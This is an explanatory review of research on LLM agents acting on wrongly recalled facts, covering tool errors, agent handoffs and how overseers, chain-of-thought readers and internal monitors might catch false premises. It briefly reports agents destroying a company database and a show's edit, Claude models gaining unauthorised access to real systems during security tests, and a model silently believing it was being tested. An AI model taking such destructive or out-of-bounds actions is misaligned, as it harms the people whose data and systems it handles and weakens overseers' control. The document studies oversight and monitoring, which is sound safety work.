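An agent's own error can come back to it as a tool result, so the formula is wrong to treat the tool as an independent source. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists wrong arguments as a cause of conflict between tools and memory, alongside outdated or false information in the tools. The factory database's reply about BOND-1 was accurate, but the agent's false belief had determined what the database looked up. An agent that trusts its tools will accept such a reply as evidence.

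Yang and colleagues found that telling models to verify tool results made them accept fewer false ones from all three kinds of tool tested, while largely preserving accuracy when the results were right. With search, reasoning also lowered the rate at which Qwen3-30B abandoned correct answers, from 75.2% to 38.5%. It would help to tell the backup agent to check the arguments it passes to a tool as well, because checking only the reply would not expose a mistake in the question.

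### How often false beliefs cause failures, and where errors start

Most studies of agent failures do not count false beliefs separately. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models and sorted the failures into seven categories. The category closest to wrong recall is false assumptions. In one example, an agent assumes that every table in a database has a column called "created_at" and repeatedly invents similar names in its queries.

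False assumptions, memory limits and forgotten instructions together made up 27.5% of the failures, so false assumptions alone accounted for less. Planning errors were much more prominent. But the study had a separate category for early mistakes that accumulate, and some of those could have begun with a false belief. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

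*AgentHallu* is a test of whether models can find the step that caused a failure. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the final result right:

t* = min{t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y*}.

Here y(τ) is the result of the original trajectory, y* is the correct result, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory that follows if step t is corrected. In one example, an agent wrongly defines three regions in its first step and then passes the definitions to a code tool. The final answer is wrong because of the error in the first step.

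The test contains 693 trajectories, 443 of them with wrong results. Human annotators read the trajectories and chose the step responsible for each wrong result, with help from solutions written by language models. Before discussion, they agreed on the step 77.9% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of trajectories with up to five steps, but in 23.9% of those with 11 or more.

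Tool errors, which include wrong arguments and missing calls, were the hardest to locate. Five leading models found 11.6% of them on average, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 19.4%. A missing call may be especially hard to locate because the record contains nothing where the check should have been.

Liu and colleagues kept only trajectories on which four models had disagreed about the error or its location, so the test is harder than ordinary monitoring, and its counts of each error type can't be used to estimate how common those errors are in practice. One type, the introduction of nonexistent or misleading facts, would include many cases of wrong recall, but the main results combine it with other planning errors.

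Models also struggled on the research trajectories that Wang, Feng and colleagues collected. On 1,000 selected trajectories with known errors, four models found the first error only 10% to 16% of the time. A method that tracked each claim and checked its evidence raised this to 20% to 24%. In the snooker case, most simpler methods flagged the point where the agent confused the winner with the loser, but missed that it had already settled on the wrong match.

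### An experiment that would isolate wrong recall

None of these studies shows how many agent failures begin with a wrongly recalled fact. The snooker agent may have remembered the wrong match or found it in an early search. Chethan's agent guessed its identifier, and Xiong and colleagues planted their faulty calls. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can locate an error in the agent's workflow but not its cause inside the model. Yang and colleagues tested what their models knew beforehand, but used the results to study the loss of correct answers rather than the effects of false ones.

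A better experiment would first ask a model for several hundred facts that affect practical tasks, such as retention periods and default settings. The model would answer each question many times, in fresh conversations and without tools. A wrong answer that stayed the same would count as a stored error rather than a guess. The researchers would then give the model tasks that depended on these facts but didn't ask for them, along with accurate documentation it could choose to open.

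To separate wrong recall from faulty planning, the researchers would pause each run when the agent first wrote down the false fact. They would then continue the run many times from each of three versions of the text: the original, one with only the false value corrected, and one with the sentence reworded but the false value kept. The reworded version would show how much editing the text affected the result. The difference in failure rates between the corrected and reworded versions would measure the effect of the false fact.

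This method can't test a fact that affects the agent's actions without appearing in its text. To test such a fact, the researchers could implant the true value in one copy of a model and the false value in another, as earlier studies did for tasks such as programming an oven, and compare the copies on the same agent tasks.

Researchers would also need to vary the tools' replies. After passing the same wrong argument to a tool, some agents would receive an empty result, some an error message listing the valid options, and some a normal-looking result about the wrong object. If agents recovered only after the error message, the main problem would be that ordinary replies don't expose false beliefs. If they often failed even then, the problem would be how they interpret evidence.

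The most useful measurement would be how often the agent opened the documentation before taking an action it couldn't reverse. If it did so equally often whether its recalled facts were right or wrong, the checks would be routine rather than prompted by uncertainty.

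## What happens to doubt when one agent passes its result to another?

Suppose the backup agent plans the migration but leaves the restore to a second agent. The first agent writes in its trace that the service keeps deleted files for 90 days, "I think, unconfirmed". It then enters 90 in the retention period field of a request form. The second agent receives the number without the caveat, so the possible error is flagged only in the first agent's trace.

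This is a handoff, a point at which one step or agent passes on a result that another will rely on.

### Why a near-tie looks like a confident choice

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that handoffs routinely make uncertain decisions look settled. The position paper, published in June, mainly argues for a way of seeing the problem and supports it with small experiments.

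Before an agent chooses what to send, it has a probability distribution π over the options. The interface Φ reduces this distribution to a single item, y* = Φ(π). For example, an agent choosing among three search queries has a probability for each but sends only one.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | What the search tool receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agent | 95% | 3% | 2% | Query 1 |
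| Undecided agent | 36% | 34% | 30% | Query 1 |

An agent that receives only a query can judge whether the query looks sensible, but not how close the sender came to choosing another. Anything the receiver calculates from the query alone will be the same whether the sender was confident or nearly chose a different query.

Summaries of search results can hide doubt in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks up where the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The next agent can't tell that the question was ambiguous.

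Shi and colleagues measured how much doubt is passed on in a handoff. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question 20 times using web search, and labelled a question uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. A classifier then tried to predict that label from what the model handed over.

| What the model handed over | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
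| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal activity | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Passing on only the answer evidently loses most of the doubt. The results are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that a single number can't convey that doubt. The label itself came from a single number, the entropy of the 20 answers, so a classifier given that number could have scored almost perfectly. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because about 79% of the 600 questions in a related analysis counted as uncertain. If the classifier faced the same mix, it could have matched its accuracy with the written description by predicting uncertainty every time.

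The classifier only had to identify doubt, not act on it. In another test, adding an uncertainty signal to the handoff reduced overconfidence in every receiving model, although the paper shows by how much only in a chart. A signal that made the receiver distrust everything would also reduce overconfidence, so the test also needs to measure how often the receiver rejected sound results.

### Does the receiver act on a warning?

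Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a single handoff. One agent drafted an answer and passed it to a second agent, which also had its own evidence, such as relevant passages or the layout of a database. Across five receiving models and five sets of tasks, the receiver was right without the draft in 2,667 cases. Seeing the draft made it wrong in 297 of them (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. Nearly all the reversals came when the draft was wrong, so the risk from a wrong draft is higher than 11%. In 77 of 82 audited reversals, the receiver had copied the sender's exact mistake.

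Relabelling the draft as "unverified tool output" made no clear difference, though some of these comparisons were small. Telling the receiver to prioritize its own evidence didn't help, and neither did letting it answer before it saw the draft. Pointing to the error helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help.

Discarding drafts would be a poor remedy because they are often right. When the sender was correct, removing its draft cut accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. Removing only suspicious drafts would improve accuracy on database queries if more than about 66% of the removed drafts were wrong, but on one set of multi-hop questions more than 94% would have to be wrong.

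So even if the form had had room for the word "unconfirmed", the word might not have changed what the second backup agent did. A note to check the retention period before scheduling the restore would have been more likely to change it. But Gong and colleagues knew where each error was, and an agent that has recalled a false fact usually lacks that information.

### From a false figure to finished prose

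In a longer chain, each agent may turn the error into something new. For *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer produced the prose, and a reviewer checked it for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text.

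Singh and Pawar injected 346 false figures across 140 questions immediately after the first stage, most of them amounts changed by 15 to 40%. In their illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

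They then added an automatic check at each handoff that compared the numbers with the true ones. The check missed 24.6% of false figures between researcher and analyst, 48.3% between analyst and writer, and 89.3% between writer and reviewer. They conclude that errors become almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative.

The third figure probably greatly overstates the chance that an error escapes the check. The widths of the published confidence intervals show that each rate is a share of all 346 false figures. Earlier corrections had left only about 85 of them in the text by the third check, which caught about 37. If those 37 were among the 85, the check missed about 57% of the remaining errors. In a separate run without corrections, a similar check still found 65% of the false figures in the writer's prose.

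GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Some of this decline may be because agents left out false figures, which then couldn't be flagged, rather than because the figures became harder to detect. In another unchecked run, about 40% of the false figures had disappeared by the end.

Checks at every handoff reduced the share of false figures that survived from 60.7% to 16.2%, while a single check at the end left 58.4%. Singh and Pawar infer that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but the final check could only flag errors. A fair comparison would let it send the report back for revision. The better argument for checking early is that the first check alone caught 75.4% of the false figures, when they were still plain numbers that a program could compare with the source.

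### When later agents reduce the errors

*Hallucination Cascade*, also from June 2026, seems to contradict this picture. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims, with 0 meaning none. In the three-agent chains, this score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

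When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, 35% of the changes were corrections and 19% made a false claim less wrong. False claims stayed the same in 21% of cases and got worse in 7%, while 11% of claims disappeared. Deletion helps explain how both measures could fall together, because part of the hallucination score counts a claim as unsupported if it resembles nothing in a list of reference facts. An agent can therefore improve its score by cutting a true detail that the list omits.

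The choice of models also explains some of the improvement. GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains, and LLaMA-3-70B always came third. In runs with a different order, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it came last. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to help the same model, but by about 0.09 rather than the full 0.15.

The remaining disagreement with Singh and Pawar probably comes from the design of the two studies.

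| | *The Hallucination Snowball* | *Hallucination Cascade* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Researchers altered correct figures | The models' own mistakes |
| Subject | Figures from company filings | Widely known topics |
| What each agent saw | Only the previous agent's text | The original prompt and all earlier answers |
| What each agent did | Turned the result into something new | Revised the answer |
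| What the study measured | The fate of each false figure | The average score of all the claims |

An agent that reads a false claim about photosynthesis can compare it with its own knowledge, but the financial analyst had nothing to compare with the false Boeing figure. The findings also conflict less than the papers' titles imply, because false claims became rarer along both chains. Even without checks, the share of false figures that remained in the financial text fell from 96.8% to 60.7%. Singh and Pawar were mainly interested in the false claims that remained.

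The second backup agent could either correct the first agent's error or repeat it. If it sees the original request and has learned the right retention period, it may correct the error. But many systems run every agent on the same model, so they would all have stored the same false fact. The chains in *Hallucination Cascade* used different models. When a single model revised its own answer, the score fell only from 0.418 to 0.371.

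Scores along a chain can also mislead because later agents discuss earlier agents' errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a system of three agents that planned holidays, and found that the judge counted an agent's report of another agent's error as a hallucination. Such a judge would penalise an agent for writing that another agent had named the wrong airport. If the judge in *Hallucination Cascade* had the same flaw, later agents corrected more errors than their scores suggest.

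Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, offer a way to fit both pictures into one model. They run a system with and without a planted error, measure how much of the difference each agent passes on, and combine these measurements along the connections between agents. For a straight chain and one kind of error, this amounts to

final difference = initial difference × g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ,

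where g is the share that each agent passes on. Three agents that each pass on 80% leave 51% of the original difference, while three that each add a fifth turn it into 173%. Across six arrangements of agents, including chains, votes and debates, the full model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The method also picked out the agent that most needed help. Giving that agent retrieved evidence raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, for 16% more tokens.

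### Passing on the alternatives

If a bare answer leaves out too much, the sender could also pass on the answers it nearly gave. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the group behind the confidence-laundering argument, turns this into a working method. For each candidate answer, the sender passes on the answer itself, a weight that reflects how strongly it favours that answer, and a set of numbers (usually 64) that summarise the related internal activity. When new evidence arrives, the receiver updates the weights:

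w̃ᵢ = (1 − α)bᵢ + αpᵢ, and then wᵢ ∝ w̃ᵢ · exp(ρᵢ).

Here bᵢ is the inherited weight of answer i, pᵢ is its weight from the new evidence alone, and α sets the balance between them. A small trained network computes ρᵢ, a further adjustment based on the internal activity and the evidence.

On one statistics question, the sender assigned a probability of 91.6% to a wrong answer, D, and 5.1% to the right one, B. An ordinary handoff would have passed on only D. After the receiver processed a worked solution, the probability of B was 76.9%, and a check of that solution raised it to 87.3%.

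The researchers tested two small models on four sets of questions. The sender saw some of the evidence or drafted some reasoning, and the receiver got further evidence in stages. LProp gave the best answers in all eight combinations of model and question set, and best distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, it answered 83.1% of yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly, against 78.7% for the best alternative. Its smallest gain was on mathematics, with one more correct answer in 314 questions. On average, it used 61% fewer tokens than a method that keeps written notes about confidence and reflects on them, and 71% fewer than one that samples alternative runs.

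Those savings don't count training, which took 512 to 4,096 questions for each combination. Training on similar questions may explain part of LProp's lead over methods that needed little or no training. LProp requires access to a model's internal activity, so it can't be used with models that developers offer only through a text interface, and a version trained for one model won't generally work with another. LProp also can't recover a right answer that is missing from the sender's list.

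Qwen3-8B initially answered 1,548 of 2,306 questions correctly across the four sets. Updating with the weights but not the sender's internal activity raised this to 1,625, and the full method raised it to 1,751. A simpler handoff, a 128-token written summary of the sender's evidence, reached 1,716, which is more than four-fifths of the full gain. Any model or person can read such a summary.

The summary described the sender's evidence rather than its level of doubt. This matters when the sender has firmly stored a wrong fact, because it may have no doubt to pass on. The backup agent could still report that the 90-day figure came from memory and that it hadn't opened the documentation. The second agent might not open the documentation even then. The LProp experiments don't show whether a doubtful handoff leads an agent to look for new evidence, because new evidence arrived on a fixed schedule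 however confident the sender was.

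## Can an overseer find the false premise in time?

Suppose a person or a second model must stop the backup agent before it deletes the files. This overseer can usually read all of the agent's text, tool calls and tool results. Only the model's developer, or someone running an open model, can also inspect its internal activity.

One line in the recorded plan is false, and the rest follows from it. Nothing in the record contradicts "90 days", so the overseer will notice the error only by already knowing the right figure or looking it up. A long plan may rely on 200 recalled facts, nearly all of them true. An overseer who has time to check 20 at random has a one-in-ten chance of checking the false one. To do better, the overseer needs a sign of which facts are doubtful or a rule for deciding which matter most.

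### Is the trace worth reading?

Jia and Mu's results with planted errors could be used to argue that reading the trace would fail on both easy and hard problems. On easy problems, models mostly ignored the wrong step and still reached the right answer, so the trace may have little to do with what the model does. On hard problems, models followed the error far more often, so the error may already have spread before anyone reads the trace.

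If an overseer flags an error that the model would have ignored on an easy task, the only harm is an unnecessary interruption. A more serious problem arises when the false premise never appears in the text, as when a model recommends a dead actress without writing that she is alive. This problem will probably grow as models learn to do more without writing out their steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its trace. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's trace harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

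The argument is weaker for hard tasks. An overseer can see an error that has spread through the text, often in several places, and there is usually some time between writing a plan and carrying it out. The backup agent writes "90 days" before it deletes anything. The overseer is too late to stop it only if they read the record afterwards or the agent acts too quickly for anyone to step in. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent that acted that quickly, destroying a company's database in nine seconds.

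Reading the trace is therefore most useful when a task is hard enough that the model has to write down its premises, and slow enough that someone can read them before the model acts. The overseer must still recognise the false premise. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a model monitor that misjudged an analysis of a program's security. The analysis relied on a mechanism that can't work, because the three text-handling functions involved all stop at the same end marker. Under stricter instructions that required quotations from the code as evidence, the monitor rejected almost every analysis.

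### Doubt that arrives at the end

An overseer might be able to use an agent's own confidence to decide where to look. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on long research tasks. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, searched the web to answer questions from the benchmarks BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam. They attempted each question eight times and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with every search or page visit. The researchers measured how well this rating, and four other measures based on the probabilities of the model's words, separated successful runs from failures.

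Verbal confidence at the final step distinguished successful runs from failed ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run or reached 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Combining the signals didn't help, and the best way of summarising confidence over time raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. The models were also overconfident. Their average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded.

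Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence. Over the next three searches, it changed direction twice and its confidence fell to 55%. It then found Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and finished at 95%. The early confidence figures were for searches it had since dropped.

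An automated search for phrases such as "try a different approach" found at least one switch of approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome before the last switch (a correlation below 0.15), but five steps after it the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. The same pattern appeared among easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

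Path switching may not be the whole explanation either, because steps after the last switch are also the closest to the end, when the agent has gathered the most evidence. In the main experiment, models estimated how likely the next step was to find useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. The researchers found the same late improvement in two other versions where models did estimate the latter, but tested those versions with only one model on two benchmarks.

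Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the whole task if its final confidence was below 90%, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting produced more right answers for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks.

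The warnings' error rates help explain why. At the halfway point, 68% of the runs with confidence below 80% went on to fail, only slightly more than the 62% of all runs that failed. About a third of the interruptions would therefore have disturbed an agent that was going to succeed, often because it switched to a better path without help. At the end, 88% of the runs with confidence below 90% had failed, and these runs made up 76% of all failures.

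A restart also clears errors that the agent picked up during the run, but it can't remove a false fact from the weights. A research agent's low final confidence often just reflects its failure to find a convincing answer. The backup agent would instead finish its work on day 0 with a tidy plan and probably high confidence, so an AUROC of 0.85 may be too optimistic for false premises that a model has firmly stored.

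### When the agent can't start again

Abandoning a web search wastes only time and computation. If the agent has already deleted files, doubt at the final step may come too late.

Li and colleagues expected early confidence to be more informative on tasks where actions have lasting effects, because changing direction is harder. They tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Agents switched paths in 50% of runs, compared with 87% on BrowseComp. Halfway through a run, the AUROC of verbal confidence ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. This is an improvement, but even at 0.78, a failing run would receive higher confidence than a successful one about a fifth of the time, an error rate few people would accept when deciding whether to let an agent delete their files.

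An outside monitor did somewhat better than the agent's own confidence on unfinished research tasks. The monitor, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's record and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Its warnings had an AUROC of 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's confidence. But this kind of monitor detects signs that an agent is struggling, and the backup agent's work goes smoothly until day 60.

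Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, are also sceptical of stated confidence, which in their experiments didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They argue that the important question is whether a different action now would change the outcome, rather than how likely the whole run is to fail.

For an action that nobody can undo, this suggests a rule that hardly depends on the agent's doubt. Let p be the chance that a premise is false, q the chance that a check would reveal this, L the loss if the agent acts on it, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

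pqL > c.

Suppose losing the files would cost $50,000, and reading the documentation costs $1 and exposes a wrong figure 90% of the time. The check is worthwhile if there is more than about a 0.002% chance that the figure is wrong, so the agent should look it up even if it is 99.9% sure. By the same reasoning, an overseer with time for only 20 checks should start with the facts on which irreversible actions depend, whether or not the agent sounds doubtful about them.

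### How well models and people find the error

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge each step of an agent's work. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or wrong. A step that depended on an earlier error also counted as wrong, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. Of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on did best. It agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps, but it correctly identified the first error, or recognised that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories.

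A judge can score well at assessing individual steps by noticing that the later part of a run has gone wrong, without finding the first error. The strongest models also leaned towards approving steps, and for an overseer, approving a wrong step is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one.

These scores are much higher than in the two earlier tests of finding the responsible step, where the best general-purpose models scored 41% and 16%. Those tests selected difficult or flawed trajectories, while Fan and colleagues included many successful runs. Their experts had help that a live overseer would lack, including official solutions and suggested labels from three models. With this help, two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps.

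People without expert training can be very good at finding errors in a model's reasoning if the record is short and clear. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong recruited 50 people through university classes to read GPT-5's solutions to short problems, some of which contained one planted error. Participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step traces, but 57.1% of the time in traces that first set out a plan and then carried it out. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct plan-style traces, compared with 7.7% of the correct plain ones. Yet more people preferred the plan-style format than any other.

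This difference matters because agents routinely write plans, but the evidence for it is limited. Each participant saw only a few altered traces, and each percentage is probably based on about 20 to 25 responses.

The study also provides little evidence about errors in recalled facts. A planted false premise always contradicted the problem or an earlier step, so a careful reader could find it without outside knowledge. In plain and plan-style traces, the researchers planted errors only in mathematics and logic problems, and the factual questions had errors only in two other formats. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps. A person who misses a contradiction in a four-step plan is unlikely to find an error in a plan of several hundred steps when nothing in the text contradicts it.

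### Overseers with the same false belief

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) divides a monitor's error into two parts. The information gap is how badly the monitor predicts what the agent will do after a given piece of reasoning. The elicitation error is how badly it judges the agent's output once it knows what that output will be. Another copy of the agent might seem to be an ideal monitor because using the agent's own model reduces the information gap to zero.

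A copy of the backup agent would correctly predict that the plan leads to a restore on day 60. But it would approve the plan, because it would also wrongly recall that the service keeps files for 90 days. Using a copy as the overseer removes errors in predicting what the agent will do, but not the error in the recalled fact, which is the problem here.

Using a different model as the overseer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured how often two agents made errors on the same cases, using 82,332 cases from a triage task. The first agent was wrong in 19.3% of cases and the second in 19.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases. Both were in fact wrong in 13.4%, so when the first agent made a mistake, the second did too about 69% of the time.

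As a result, 57.2% of the system's overall errors came in cases where the agents agreed, and a monitor triggered only by disagreement would miss all of them. For dangerous underestimates, the share was 90.6%. That share is high partly because the system resolved disagreements in favour of the more cautious assessment, which removed many of the underestimates in cases where the agents disagreed.

Judges built from language models have similar problems. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews studies that found substantial dependence between models' errors, and warns that models from different providers don't necessarily fail independently. None of this work directly measures how often a monitor shares an agent's wrongly recalled fact. Sharing is probably most likely for outdated facts and popular misinformation, since most developers train on much of the same public text.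 A second model should be better at catching an invented date or identifier, because it would probably invent a different one.

### What internal monitors can add

Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity could help when the text leaves something out. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. These monitors are part of that work.

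Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a tool made of two models to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The first model describes a piece of internal activity in plain language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which favors informative descriptions. The tool revealed cases in which Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported preliminary findings from a new version of a different method, which was better than earlier versions at showing the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

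Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Even a perfect translation would show only what the model has stored, whether or not it is true. If the agent has firmly stored the wrong retention period, the translation would read "90 days", just as the agent's text does. Probes have the same weakness. Internal monitors should be most useful for finding premises that the model never writes down, such as an unstated link between two facts, and for revealing uncertainty that its answer omits. Someone still has to check whether those premises are true.

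### Which remedies are worth their cost?

The table compares four ways to catch a false premise before an agent acts on it.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about key premises in a fresh context | One or more short questions per premise | Guesses and failed recall | Firmly stored errors |
| Record where each fact came from | A few words per fact | Nothing by itself, but it shows which facts nobody has checked | Premises the agent never writes down |
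| Look facts up before irreversible actions | Usually one tool call per fact | Any error that a reliable source contradicts | Facts the agent doesn't realise it is relying on |
| Have a separate model check the work | Another model's reading at each checkpoint | Errors the second model doesn't share | Errors common to both models |

Asking the model about a claim in a new conversation takes little compute. GPT-4 rejected most of its own snowballed claims this way, which suggests that the check can work. An overseer can also repeat the entire task, which takes more compute. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared methods of predicting failure for five models on four sets of tool-using tasks. Comparing a run with three further attempts was often the best method, while asking the model to assess its own run was usually the best low-compute method. No method worked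 well for every model and task. Repeating a task is also impractical if each run deletes real files, unless the agent can use a safe copy of the system.

Recording sources has the least direct evidence behind it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) offers some indirect support. It had agents report their confidence in an action separately from their uncertainty about what the user wanted. Compared with using a single confidence score, this improved a measure that penalizes both missed and unnecessary requests for clarification by 73% on one benchmark, averaged over five models. This suggests that asking an agent about a specific kind of uncertainty can be more useful than asking about its confidence in general.

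Another advantage of a label such as "from memory" is that an agent can apply it correctly even to a fact it doesn't doubt. But the label helps only if it leads to a check. Gong and colleagues found that calling a draft "unverified" made no clear difference to how the next agent used it.

The evidence for separate checkers is stronger. *ReplayRCA* (2026) had five models supervise other agents during their tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced the largest net improvements, 29.1 and 27.5 points. They also wrote much more reasoning than the others, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens at each checkpoint, compared with 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Four of the five supervisors rarely interrupted a run that was going well, and such interruptions did almost no harm.

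These results are compatible with the failure of midway intervention in *Last Step Matters*, because that method relied on the agent's own confidence, while these supervisors could examine what the agent had done. However, the improvement covers failures of every kind, so it doesn't show how well the supervisors would catch wrongly recalled facts.

Looking up facts before irreversible actions seems the best place to start. It works even if the agent and every monitor share the same false belief, because the correct figure comes from outside them. Documentation helped considerably in the office tasks that Pysklo and colleagues studied, at least when a task involved an unfamiliar feature. Developers can also build the lookup into the deletion tool, so it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

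### Catastrophic risk or ordinary unreliability?

The best argument that false recall could contribute to a catastrophe is that many copies of a model can share the same error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain stored fact is wrong, and 1,000 agents rely on it. If each agent had its own independent chance of error, about ten would fail and the rest could carry on. If they all run on the same weights, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all of them will, including any copies that serve as monitors. The average number of failures is the same, but when all the agents fail together, there may be no working backup.

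This would be much more dangerous if the agents controlled important systems and people had stopped checking them because they were nearly always right. Some false premises could also remove an agent's reasons for caution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet.

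Anthropic also took a long time to find all the cases. Its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company didn't discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. The false statement in these cases came from the instructions, not from wrong recall. But an agent that wrongly remembered a live system as a test system would have a similar reason to think its actions were harmless.

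However, the backup agent isn't trying to hide its mistake, so documentation, permissions and approvals should work much better against it than against a model that deceives its overseers. Most false facts would also cause scattered failures rather than ones that serve a common goal. Once one failure has exposed a shared error, the developer can correct it for every copy of the model.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) compares agents that run computer systems to the automation in a control system. On this view, false recall is a new cause of a familiar kind of accident. Engineers already limit the damage from such accidents with backups, restricted access and gradual rollouts, which can work whatever the cause.

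No public investigation appears to have traced a serious incident to a fact that an agent wrongly recalled. Agents have destroyed valuable work, including the database that Mallett describes and, reportedly, the finished season of a show covered in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. But investigators can't tell from the loss alone whether an agent misremembered something, guessed or misunderstood its instructions. Few are likely to question the model repeatedly to find out, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that wrongly recalled facts don't cause serious incidents.

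The ordinary view seems right for most of what agents do today, but it depends on failures appearing soon enough for someone to learn from them. A gradual rollout protects against a shared false premise only if the consequences appear faster than the rollout proceeds. Suppose a company introduces the backup agent in one department each week, and each time the agent deletes files on its first day. The first restore fails on day 60, when nine departments have already handed over their files. The four most recent can still recover them, but the other five cannot.
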